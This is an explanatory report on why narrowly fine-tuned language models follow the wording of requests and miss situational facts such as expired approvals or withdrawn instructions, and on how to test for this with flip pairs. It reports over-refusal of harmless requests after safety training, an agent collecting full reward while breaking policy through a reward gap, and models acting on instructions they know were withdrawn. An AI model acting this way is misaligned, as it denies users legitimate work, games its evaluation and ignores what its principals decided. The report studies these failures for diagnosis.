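# Why fine-tuned language models fail on rules that depend on the situation, and how to test for it

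## Rules that depend on the situation, and how fine-tuning teaches them

A state-dependent rule is a rule whose correct action changes when the facts change, even if the wording of the request doesn't. For example, under the rule "Pay the invoice while the approval lasts", the same request calls for a payment on Thursday, when the approval is still valid, and a question back to the user on Monday, when it has expired. Developers who build assistants on large language models, which are programs that generate text, often teach such rules by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the behaviour they want. Fine-tuning is narrow when the examples come from one task or a few templates. The resulting model may follow the wording of a request and miss the facts that determine the correct action.

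### A tool-using assistant

Assistants of this kind can take actions as well as answer questions. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the process in five steps. The application sends the model a request with a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, which names a function and its arguments. The application runs the function, sends the result back, typically as a string, and receives either a final reply or further calls. At each step, the model therefore works from a growing record of instructions, messages, earlier calls and their results, which this report calls the history.

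An office assistant that can pay invoices, cancel meetings and share files might have three rules that depend on the situation. Under its expiry rule, it may pay an invoice only while an approval for that invoice is still valid. Under its authority rule, it may share a file only if the file's owner, or someone the owner has put in charge, has agreed. Under its reference rule, when told to "cancel it", the assistant must cancel the meeting that "it" refers to at that point in the conversation, or ask which one if two meetings fit.

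Commercial policies contain many such conditions. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a customer-service desk where the agent may exchange an order only if its status is "delivered", and may cancel or modify a pending order only once. The agent therefore cannot tell from a customer's request alone whether an exchange is allowed.

### Two ways to arrive at the same action

An assistant that follows a state-dependent rule computes its action like this:

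action = f(state(history))

Here *state* stands for the facts that hold at the moment of action, such as the time, the live permissions and the objects under discussion. The function state(·) works these facts out from the history, and f is the rule that turns them into an action. A surface rule takes a shorter route:

action = g(local wording)

A surface rule links a word, a format or a position in the text directly to an action. For example, an assistant might pay whenever a message contains "please pay". It will be right as long as every such message happens to be covered by a valid approval.

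The rows below show the difference by keeping the request fixed and varying the rest of the history. In each row, the last message is "Please pay the Northfield invoice", and a lookup has returned an amount of €1,400.

| Earlier in the conversation | Time of the request | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| On Monday the finance manager approves Northfield invoices up to €2,000, until Friday | Thursday | Pay |
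| The same approval | The following Monday | Ask for a new approval |
| The same approval; on Wednesday the manager writes "Hold off on Northfield until I have spoken to them" | Thursday | Do not pay |
| The same approval, from a colleague with no say over payments | Thursday | Ask the finance manager |

A g that reacts to "please pay" gives one answer to all four rows. (Two rows with different correct actions form a flip pair, the basic unit of a test for such rules.)

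The distinction between f and g holds even though a language model receives only text. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the model as a function from one string to another. The contents of databases and other tools lie outside the model, and surrounding software appends each tool's output to its next input. On this description, f(state(history)) is as much a function of text as g is, but the two functions need different parts of the text and process those parts differently. To act correctly in the third row, the assistant has to combine the date of the request, the end date in Monday's approval, the amount in the lookup, and a withdrawal that contains neither "pay" nor "invoice", whereas g needs only two words of the last message.

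Linguists use the term "situation" for what lies between the text and the action. Li, Nye and Andreas (2022), in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, define it as a set of facts that are known or can be inferred about the things under discussion, which is much less than a full description of the world. They trained models to condition their output on the situation as well as on the raw text.

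A model can read individual facts correctly but fail to combine them when they are scattered through a record. For *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) generated 1,200 decision problems. Each had a record of past steps that established eight yes-or-no facts, and an ordered list of four rules, where the first rule that applied determined the right action. They tested mostly models that pick from a list of options in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. One of these, JEV, answered questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly and chose the right action every time when given a bare list of the facts. Given the record instead, it chose correctly in 79% of cases, and adding a summary of the relevant facts to the record raised this to 97%. Not all models had this weakness, as Gemma-4-31B reached 99% from the record alone. The study shows that state(·)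 can be hard to compute, but it did not fine-tune any model on the rules it tested, so it provides no evidence about how narrow fine-tuning affects that computation.

### What the training methods change

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer collects example histories, attaches to each the response a good assistant would give, and trains the model to reproduce that response token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a history x and a response made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss that training reduces is

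loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is low if the recorded token got a high probability, and training raises that probability by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Some models start every tool call with a special token, so the token at a single position determines whether the model replies or acts.

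No term in this sum represents the approval, its end date or the withdrawal. If g produces the recorded tokens as reliably as f does, the two have the same loss, and training often favours the simpler cue. OpenAI's *Fine tuning with function-calling*, a worked example for an older model, shows how little state such a task may involve. It fine-tunes a model to fly a drone by pairing prompts with the correct function call. Its baseline test prompts are single commands with no earlier turns, such as "Take off the drone to 50 meters", and the wording alone determines which function to call. The model should learn g for that task, but the same data format causes problems when a developer uses it for a rule about approvals.

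Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to selected weight matrices, stored as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an addition of rank 64 has about 524,000 adjustable values instead of 16.8 million. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) used that rank to train models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on conversations in which a user adds, changes and withdraws formatting instructions. LoRA limits how far and in which directions the weights can move, but it doesn't change the loss, so it doesn't directly favor f over g.

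Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same history, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the variant that Varshney and Yadav used, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the model. In most of their pairs, the worse response obeyed an instruction that the user had already withdrawn. SFT cannot mark such responses as bad, and removing them from the dataset does not push the model away from them.

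In reinforcement learning the model generates whole runs of its own, a program or a judge scores each run, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) writes the goal for a tool-calling agent as

J(π) = E[R(τ)]

where π is the agent's policy, τ a run that the policy produces and R the reward for that run. A reward can depend on state directly. In τ-bench a run scores 1 if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the replies contain the required information, and 0 otherwise, so an agent that exchanges an undelivered order gets nothing. Even this check has a hole, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge: an agent can issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, in breach of the policy, and still collect the full reward. Whatever the reward leaves out,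 training has no reason to teach.

### Familiar tests and held-out tests

A fine-tuned model usually does well on new items that resemble its training data, even if it has learned only a surface rule, as long as the cue and the correct action still go together. Testing whether the rule has carried over requires items that differ from training in a controlled way. For the office assistant, "settle what we owe Northfield" is held-out wording if every training request said "pay the invoice". Links to shared files that expire after a week are a held-out domain if all the training examples of expiry concerned invoices. The reference rule is a held-out rule family if the assistant was trained only on expiry and authority.

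A model can score much lower on held-out items than on familiar ones. Varshney and Yadav tested their 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 240 conversations with the instruction types and phrasings of the training data, 300 with new phrasings and tasks, and 300 that drew on eighteen instruction types, six of them absent from training. After two stages of SFT, the model wrote out the exact list of current and withdrawn instructions for 92% of turns in the first set and 51% in the third. One wrong entry makes the whole list count as wrong, and the 51% covers familiar instruction types as well as unseen ones. Even so, results from the first set alone would have suggested that the model had almost mastered the task.

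All three sets cover only formatting, so they don't show whether a rule learned there would hold for payments or files. The same limit applies to *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, which says its setting does not measure generalization to unseen tasks or domains.

### Availability, tracking and obedience

A wrong payment looks the same whatever caused it. For a state-dependent rule there are three places to look for the cause.

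Availability fails when the assistant cannot see or look up the relevant fact. For example, an approval ended on Friday, but the messages carry no dates and no tool returns the time. The state of the world includes more than the history. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a later customer-service benchmark, defines that state as the databases plus the log of everything the parties said and did, and an agent learns what is in a database only by querying it. A fact that a tool call would reveal therefore counts as available, and failing to make the call is a different fault.

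Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested how a missing fact affects models' decisions. They asked 18 general-purpose models, none narrowly fine-tuned for the task, to decide whether an earlier tool result was still fresh enough to use, and compared the decisions with human judgments. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. With timestamps in every message, no model passed 65%. The models needed the timestamps to do much better than guessing, but adding them still left most of the gap to a perfect score.

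Tracking fails when the facts are available but the model works out the state wrongly. For example, every message carries its date, but the assistant, if asked, says the approval still stands because it has overlooked Wednesday's withdrawal. Before any fine-tuning, Varshney and Yadav prompted the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write down the current state before each answer. The state it wrote matched the true state 0.3% of the time, and its answers were worse than without the prompt.

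Obedience fails when the model works out the state correctly but acts against it. For example, the assistant answers that the approval is gone, then pays anyway. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, reports a programming example in which models sometimes wrote code that still enforced a withdrawn requirement, beneath a comment stating that the requirement was gone. Acting on a withdrawn instruction is called relapse. The relapse rate in an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.011 to 0.403 as instructions accumulated, while the rates in stronger models stayed near zero.

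Larger models also fail to obey rules. Li, Krishnan and Padman edited one field in a customer's record so that the policy now required a different tool call. Four strong models answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but across 83 matched cases they changed their tool call only 22% to 57% of the time. The best system in the comparison did so 72% of the time. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports the same pattern for a simpler decision, whether to call a tool at all. In most errors, the model's internal signals correctly indicated whether a tool was needed, but the model did the opposite.

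Writing out its reasoning before acting can help a model. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) takes the share of cases in which a model judges correctly but acts wrongly, and subtracts the share in which it judges wrongly but acts correctly. On tasks that always needed a tool, the difference was 42.58 points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons first. A difference near zero can also mean that the two kinds of mismatch cancel out. A model can also disobey by doing too much. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) scored agents that managed a simulated supply chain. Some agents failed to respond to a problem they had correctly diagnosed, and some responses cost more than they protected. An office assistant that froze every supplier's payments after the message about Northfield would make the second mistake.

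To tell tracking from obedience, a tester needs to ask the right question. Suppose the tester asks whether the finance manager approved Northfield's invoices, and the assistant correctly says yes. That answer is correct on both Thursday and the following Monday, but only Thursday's payment is right, so a correct answer followed by a wrong payment doesn't prove that the assistant failed at obedience rather than tracking. Li, Krishnan and Padman give a condition that a tester can check without running any model. At least one action must be right in all the situations that share the same correct answers. The question "Does an approval from someone entitled to give it cover this invoice now?" meets this condition for all four rows of the table.

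## Why the same training examples can teach the wording instead of the rule

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the office assistant on 1,000 conversations about invoices. In half of them, the approval is still valid and the assistant pays. In the other half, the approval has expired and the assistant asks for a new one. The request happens to be worded "please pay" whenever the approval is valid and "can we still pay this?" whenever it has expired. A model could therefore choose the right action in every conversation either by checking the approval or by reading only the last message. Researchers use the term "shortcut learning" for a model's reliance on a cue that works in the training data but fails elsewhere.

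### How little the loss separates the cue from the rule

A short calculation shows how much the real rule gains over the cue. Let r be the share of examples in which the cue points to the correct action, and assume that there are two possible actions and that the cue is equally reliable for both. A predictor that sees only the cue gets the lowest loss by giving probability r to the action that the cue suggests and 1 − r to the other. Its average loss on the decision is

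decision loss = −[r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]

in nats, the unit that comes with natural logarithms. A predictor that works out the state correctly can bring this loss to zero. The last column below spreads the loss over a reply of 40 tokens, because training software usually reports an average per token.

| r | Exceptions in 1,000 examples | Decision loss (nats) | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
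| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 0.199 | 0.005 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 0.611 | 0.015 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 0.693 | 0.017 |

At r = 1, the cue and the rule predict the training replies equally well. At r = 0.95, the rule predicts them better by 0.199 nats per reply. The whole difference comes from the point where the reply turns towards paying or asking, because the rest is equally easy to predict either way. Averaged over the reply, the difference is 0.005 nats per token, which a developer watching the training curve could easily overlook.

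The remaining loss pushes the weights towards something that fits the training examples better than the cue does, but not necessarily towards the rule. With 50 exceptions in 1,000 conversations, a model can memorise the exceptions, for instance by learning to ask whenever one supplier's name appears. Its training loss then falls to zero, although it has learned nothing about expiry.

The problem shows up on a test where the cue and the state vary independently and each action is right half the time. The cue-only predictor scores 50% on this test, whatever r was in training. It is also overconfident. After training at r = 0.95, its average loss is 1.52 nats, compared with 0.69 for a predictor that gives both actions equal probability.

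*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which two rules fit all 200 training examples. Each example gives two numbers and an answer that is both 2 more than the first number and 2 less than the second. The test used pairs for which the rules give different answers. For 17 and 5, adding 2 to the first number gives 19, and subtracting 2 from the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B added to the first number in 65.3% of test cases and subtracted from the second in 34.7%.

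When every training prompt stated which number mattered, correct answers rose from 34.7% to 51.6% if the second number was the relevant one, but fell from 65.3% to 54.2% if it was the first. The test prompts omitted this statement, whereas an assistant in use would normally have its policy in the prompt, so the result doesn't rule out that a written policy helps. But it suggests that developers can't rely on a sentence in the training prompts to make the model learn the right rule.

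A cue can mislead a model even if it is wrong in many of the training examples. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to choose among five diagnoses based on a patient description. Some descriptions included a diagnosis suggested early on by someone else, which added no clinical evidence and was right in 70% of those training cases. The fine-tuned model scored 65.8% on test cases without a suggestion and 37.0% on the same cases with a misleading one. The model might have deferred to suggestions before fine-tuning, so the training data may not explain the whole drop.

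Cues like these often come from how people put a dataset together. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as confounding, in which one cause, the curation of the data, produces both the behaviour the developer wants and an accompanying feature. The model cannot separate the two as long as training treats the dataset as a single signal. In the invoice example, the confounder is the writer's habit of phrasing valid and expired cases differently.

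### What tips the balance between two rules that fit

When two rules fit the training examples equally well, other things determine which one a model learns, including training data for a different task. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. English does this by moving the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "the cat that can swim will sleep" becomes "will the cat that can swim sleep?". A simpler linear rule moves the first auxiliary, which here would wrongly be "can". The training questions used only sentences for which both rules give the same result, such as "the cat will chase the dogs that can swim".

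Every model was trained on the same question examples and scored 100% on new sentences of the familiar kind. On sentences where the rules give different answers, the results depended on a second task, in which the model repeated a statement. When the repeated statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, the models strongly favoured the correct hierarchical rule. When the clauses came only at the end, or when there was no second task, none of the 50 training runs learned that rule.

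The variety of the data affected whether the models settled on a rule. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct sentence structures in the repeated statements. With fewer than 5, models memorised the structures they had seen and failed on new ones. With 5 to 20, their behaviour on the separating sentences swung back and forth during training. With 50 or more, they settled on a general rule. When almost all the sentences favoured the linear rule, however, greater variety made the models settle on that rule. By analogy, a thousand paraphrases of "please pay", all with a valid approval, could teach the office assistant to apply its shortcut to more wordings without making the shortcut any more correct.

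The random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices, also affected the results. On some mixtures of data, runs that differed only in their seed ended near either 100% or 0% on the separating sentences, so a single successful run is weak evidence of what the same data would teach in another run. These models had four or six layers and a vocabulary of 72 words. A large pretrained model starts with far more knowledge of language, so the thresholds of 5 and 50 structures shouldn't be expected to apply to it.

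A pretrained model may already be able to behave in several ways, in which case fine-tuning could change how often each behaviour appears without teaching a new one. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, formalise this by treating the model as a mixture:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + … + wₙπₙ(y | x)

Each πᵢ is a fixed policy that gives probabilities for a response y to a prompt x, and the weights wᵢ sum to 1. They write each weight as wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ) and let reinforcement learning adjust the numbers ηᵢ. If policy i earns an average reward rᵢ on the training tasks, the average for the whole mixture is R = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ, and following the gradient gives

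dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

A policy with an above-average reward gains weight, and every policy that earns less than the best eventually disappears. Suppose that f, which checks the approval, and g, which reacts to "please pay", tie for the highest reward, r*. The difference between their η values changes at the rate (w_f − w_g)(r* − R). While weaker policies remain in the mixture, r* is larger than the average reward R, so whichever of f and g was likelier at the start extends its lead. Training can therefore strengthen a small initial preference for the shortcut g, even though f earns the same reward.

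The experiment behind this account used Gemma 3 1B, a small model. SFT first taught it two ways of responding to multiple-choice questions. Under the name Alice, it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and under the name Bob it did the reverse. It used each name about half the time. Reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions then raised accuracy on them from 0.40 to 0.63 and cut accuracy on B-labelled questions from 0.40 to 0. Both sets contained the same questions, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them but had switched to responding as Alice.

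In a version with years as labels, the model had learned three policies, under which it answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions moved it to the matching policy each time, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. This result is partly due to the experiment's design, since none of the three policies allowed the model to answer 2027 questions. Barzdukas and colleagues call their setups deliberately simple and artificial. The experiments show that training can work this way, but not that ordinary fine-tuning on approvals does.

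### Refusals that attach to harmless phrases

Safety training shows the same problem with everyday language. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests by pairing such requests with refusals, but most words in a harmful request are harmless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving them legally.

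An "uncensored" 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model refused 3.63% of these rewritten requests before training and 100% after SFT on harmful requests alone. The 100% figure is weak evidence that the model had learned to refuse particular phrases, since always refusing would also fit training data in which every answer is a refusal. A second run gives better evidence because its training data also included ordinary requests with helpful answers. That model refused 71.37% of the rewritten requests, and 45.38% when further rewriting removed several of the objects and events in the original request. The model therefore refused harmless requests more often when their wording was closer to the harmful training examples.

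The content of the ordinary examples mattered more than their number. The Llama 3 model refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems when the mix included about 22,000 general-purpose examples, but only 0.99% when it included 248 examples built from the harmless parts of the harmful requests. But the share of harmful requests that got past the model in one test rose from 1.36% to 7.95%. Mathematics problems share little wording with harmful requests, so refusal must have spread beyond the phrases that Xue and colleagues identified.

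The 248 examples work somewhat like one half of a flip pair, because they keep much of the request and change what makes refusal correct. But a harmful request usually contains the evidence of harm, so a model can improve by learning a better set of words. By contrast, a request may contain no evidence that an approval has expired.

### Does reinforcement learning avoid the problem?

Many researchers have looked for an explanation in the training method. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules could be changed. In the card game GeneralPoints, the model must use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards, and the prompt says what the face cards are worth. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task V-IRL, the test replaced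 compass directions such as "north" with relative ones such as "left".

Chu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on one rule and tested it on the other. SFT made performance on the unseen rule worse, and reinforcement learning made it better. In the text version of the navigation task, accuracy per step under the unseen rule fell from 80.8% to 1.3% with SFT and rose to 91.8% with reinforcement learning. In the text version of the card game, success fell from 11.5% to 3.4% with SFT and rose to 15.0% with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs began from a model that had already received some SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise its output format. They therefore compared more SFT with a switch to reinforcement learning.

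Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute much of the failure to the training prompts. They trained models on GeneralPoints and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban data had 3,981 board positions, each with the right move, and every prompt named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts defined new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. Since the names never changed in training, the model could ignore the part of the prompt that defined them and still reach the lowest possible loss.

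To check this explanation, they built a "fake" test in which the prompt gave the moves new names but the scoring accepted only the old ones. A model that had stopped using the definitions should do well on this test. The new names used letters, numbers or a mixture of symbols. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Old names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Fake test |
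|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, fixed names | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0 |
| SFT on reasoning and answers, fixed names | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0 |

The model trained with fixed names kept answering "up" when the prompt told it to answer "1". It could solve the puzzle, and its only error was not using the names that the prompt specified. Earlier in training, models had mostly used valid new names, so fine-tuning had weakened an ability they already had. We can't tell from the scores whether the model lost track of which names applied or failed to follow the instruction to use them.

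Changing the names from example to example, without changing the training method, removed most of the failure. This is strong evidence against the view that SFT can only memorise, but weaker evidence that it equals reinforcement learning in general, because Lin and colleagues used only two tasks and two models and picked the best checkpoint by its average over the test variants. Their reinforcement learning baseline was also uneven, with the Llama version reaching only 0.43 on Sokoban with the old names. In GeneralPoints, varied card values helped when a face card counted as 5 or 7, but without written-out reasoning both models stayed at or below 0.10 when all the face cards counted as 12.

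Reinforcement learning's advantage may come from changing the model less. Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained this way stayed closer to the original model than SFT models did. A model that changes less may keep its ability to read a stated rule. Consistent with this, penalising SFT for moving away from the original model improved its performance on changed instructions, although less than varied prompts did.

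Models trained with reinforcement learning can still learn shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. The reward depended only on the final answer. In one run, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. When the same tag later appeared on school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web 40.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it), so a test that scored only answers would have missed the shortcut.

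Putting tags that suggested programming on the mathematics problems produced no comparable rise in needless code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to what the agent learned in training, where its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on mathematics. When they put the programming tags on the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. So a cue's effect seems to depend on its meaning as well as on the agent's competence at the task. If the pattern holds for requests, "please pay" is a dangerous cue for an assistant that is good at paying, because the words already suggest the action.

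Training length further complicates the comparison. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written-out reasoning. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was much better at mathematics but had gained little in some other subjects and got worse at some tasks. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on a science test. Lin and colleagues saw the opposite pattern on renamed moves, where success rose briefly and then collapsed as training on fixed prompts continued.

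The two results are compatible because the studies used different data. Long solutions contain steps such as checking and backtracking, which are useful in other subjects and take time to learn. More training on a fixed prompt doesn't reward a model for using the part that never changes. Ren and colleagues also found that low-quality solutions hurt performance and that weaker models copied the length of the reasoning but gained little from it. Even the successful runs made models more likely to answer harmful requests. The study's main results concern reasoning in new subjects, which is a different ability from following a rule that has changed. In a test of instruction-following, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% before this training, 68.9% after training on the long reasoning, and 71.7% after training on the final solutions alone.

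Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, accepts that it does and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. For an assistant's approvals, it is more useful to ask whether the training signal (an example or a reward) changes when the state changes.

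### A narrow rule that did transfer

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can have effects beyond those examples. In *Rule enforcement in LLMs*, Franch, Roberti and Blanzieri (2024) used LoRA to train two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 Chat and Mistral, on just 50 examples. In training, the models acted as a driving licence application form for Italy or the United States. They asked for the applicant's age and had to object if it was too low or unrealistically high. The tests used other places and forms. Each figure is the share of correct responses in ten trials.

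| Form | Llama 2, before → after | Mistral, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence in a place absent from training | 0% → 100% | 30% → 100% |
| Marriage | 0% → 70% | 40% → 80% |
| Pension | 0% → 40% | 30% → 60% |
| Camp registration | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The camp form is a control because it accepts children. Both models let a 12-year-old register, so they had not just learned to reject low numbers. The pension result is harder to interpret. Its example applicant is 23, old enough to drive but too young to retire, so a model that had learned "object if under 18" would fail to object. The lower scores on this form are consistent with the models having learned that rule, although there were still some correct objections. With ten trials, a rise from three correct responses to six could easily be chance.

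Apart from the camp form, the tests on new forms used only applicants who were too young. A model that objected to everyone who filled in a marriage form would have scored 100%. A flip pair, with one applicant below the limit and one above it, would have exposed such a model. Franch and colleagues also chose a rule whose contents the models had already learned, so the training only had to teach them to check the applicant's age and object if it was below the minimum for marriage. This may be why 50 examples were enough, and it fits the idea that fine-tuning can bring out a behaviour the backbone already has.

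Bateni, Pratt and Whitehead (2025) report a second positive result in *LLM Game Rule Understanding Through Out-of-Distribution Fine-Tuning*. They generated questions about variants of Solitaire and paired each question with a written explanation of the answer. Fine-tuning on some variants also improved performance on variants that the models had not trained on. Here too, the rules differed between examples, so a model could not do well by memorising one set of rules.

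### How these tasks differ from the assistant's rules

All these tasks resemble state-dependent rules because familiar wording can appear with different correct answers. They differ in where the model finds the fact that decides the answer.

| Task | What decides the correct action | Where the model finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a question | The structure of the sentence | In the sentence itself |
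| Refusing a request | The intent behind it | Mostly in the request |
| Sokoban with renamed moves | The board and the current names | Together in one prompt |
| GeneralPoints | The cards and their current values | Together in one prompt |
| Age limits | The applicant's age and the legal minimum | In the user's answer and the model's own knowledge |
| Paying an invoice | The approval, its limits, the time and any withdrawal | Across earlier messages and tool results |

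Sokoban comes close in one respect, since the board changes after every move and the right move changes with it. But each prompt includes the complete current board, so the model never has to reconstruct it from earlier moves. The prompts for the card game and the puzzle likewise contain the current rule and no older version that contradicts it, whereas an office assistant may see both Monday's approval and Wednesday's withdrawal.

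A model that fails to apply a definition placed directly in its prompt is unlikely to account for a withdrawal several messages back, so failure on the simpler tasks is a bad sign for the assistant. Success is less informative, because a model may use a stated fact correctly and still lose track of one that changes. Varshney and Yadav's conversations, in which users withdraw earlier instructions, are closer to the assistant's problem, as is a study of procedures that models learned through LoRA.

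## Two experiments on what fine-tuned models learn about state

### Relapse before any special training

Relapse, which Zhu also calls "revocation inertia", means obeying an instruction after it has been withdrawn. A reply that only mentions the old instruction, perhaps to confirm that it no longer applies, doesn't count. To measure relapse, Zhu wrote scripts in which a user sets a Python task, demands several extra helper functions and later withdraws the request for one of them. A program then checks whether the final code still contains that function.

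Zhu found that Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, relapsed far more often as the number of demands in a script grew from two to eight. The model already relapsed in 23% of cases at the turn where the user withdrew the demand, and the rate didn't change detectably over later turns, which is evidence against gradual forgetting. The model wasn't copying its own earlier work either, because the scripts contained only user messages and it wrote code once, at the end.

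Zhu tested general-purpose models without narrow fine-tuning, so these results don't tell us whether training makes relapse better or worse.

### A running list of what still applies

Varshney and Yadav tried to remove relapse by training. Their method, StateWise, teaches a model to keep a list of the instructions in force and the instructions withdrawn. They generated conversations of four to eight turns from templates. The user adds, amends and revokes instructions about format, and in half of the conversations also asks about something unrelated before returning to the task. A conversation might go like this:

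| User's message | In force | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarise the travel policy in three bullet points, all in capitals" | Three bullets; capitals | None |
| "Make it five bullet points" | Five bullets; capitals | Three bullets |
| "You can drop the capitals" | Five bullets | Three bullets; capitals |
| "Now do the same for the expenses policy" | Five bullets | Three bullets; capitals |

When the user amends an instruction, the old version moves to the withdrawn list. The program that generates the conversation makes all the edits, so it has the correct list after every turn and nobody has to label anything. Other small programs check the replies, for example by counting bullets or looking for lower-case letters.

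Persistence is the share of active instructions that a reply obeys, and relapse is the share of withdrawn instructions that it still obeys. A conversation counts as a success only if every reply obeys every active instruction and no withdrawn ones. Replies can obey some withdrawn instructions by accident. For example, about 95% of unconstrained replies avoid a given forbidden word. The relapse score therefore excludes every type of instruction that more than 10% of unconstrained replies satisfied.

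Training has three stages:

1. The model learns from 9,238 examples by SFT. Some are single requests with format instructions, some ask for the list that belongs to a conversation, and some supply the correct list and ask for a reply.
2. The model writes its own list and reply for each turn of new conversations. A turn goes into a second round of SFT only if the list is exactly right and the reply obeys every active instruction and none of the withdrawn ones that count towards relapse.
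3. The model learns by DPO from 931 pairs of replies to the same conversation. One reply in each pair passes all the checks. The other obeys a withdrawn instruction in about 70% of the pairs and breaks an active one in the rest.

### Better lists, more relapse

Varshney and Yadav predicted that the first two stages would reduce relapse, but relapse nearly doubled. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The held-out set includes six types of instruction that never appeared in training, and the familiar set has none.

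| Version of the model | Persistence, held-out | Relapse, held-out | Relapse, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.799 | 0.130 | 0.110 |
| SFT on single requests only | 0.847 | 0.164 | 0.148 |
| After stage one | 0.841 | 0.254 | 0.281 |
| After stage two | 0.853 | 0.246 | 0.258 |
| After stage three | 0.834 | 0.094 | 0.042 |

On the familiar set, the stage-two model wrote a wrong list in only 8% of turns, yet it obeyed 26% of the withdrawn instructions. Wrong lists can explain only part of that, so the model must often have tracked the state without obeying it, correctly listing an instruction as withdrawn and then following it anyway.

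Writing the list also did not reduce relapse. When Varshney and Yadav ran the same weights without asking for a list, relapse stayed at 0.246 on the held-out set and fell to 0.203 on the familiar one. The model had learned to produce a correct list and a well-formatted reply, but there is little sign that it used the list to decide the reply.

A surface rule would explain these results. If SFT mostly rewards a model for following format instructions, the model becomes more likely to follow one that appears anywhere in the conversation, even if it was later withdrawn. Persistence and relapse then rise together. The model trained on single requests fits this pattern, since its training data contained no withdrawals and both of its scores went up. However, its rise in relapse was small, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

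### Why removing the relapses was not enough

One reason the model still relapsed is that the stage-two filter removed the hardest situations from the training data, along with the replies that relapsed. The model had four attempts at each turn, and if none passed, Varshney and Yadav dropped the turn and ended the conversation there. If one attempt in ten passes on average, all four fail 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so most turns of that difficulty never reach the training data. Of 11,243 turns, 9,920 passed the filter. Relapse was a reason for rejection in 887 turns, a broken active instruction in 411 and a wrong list in 158.

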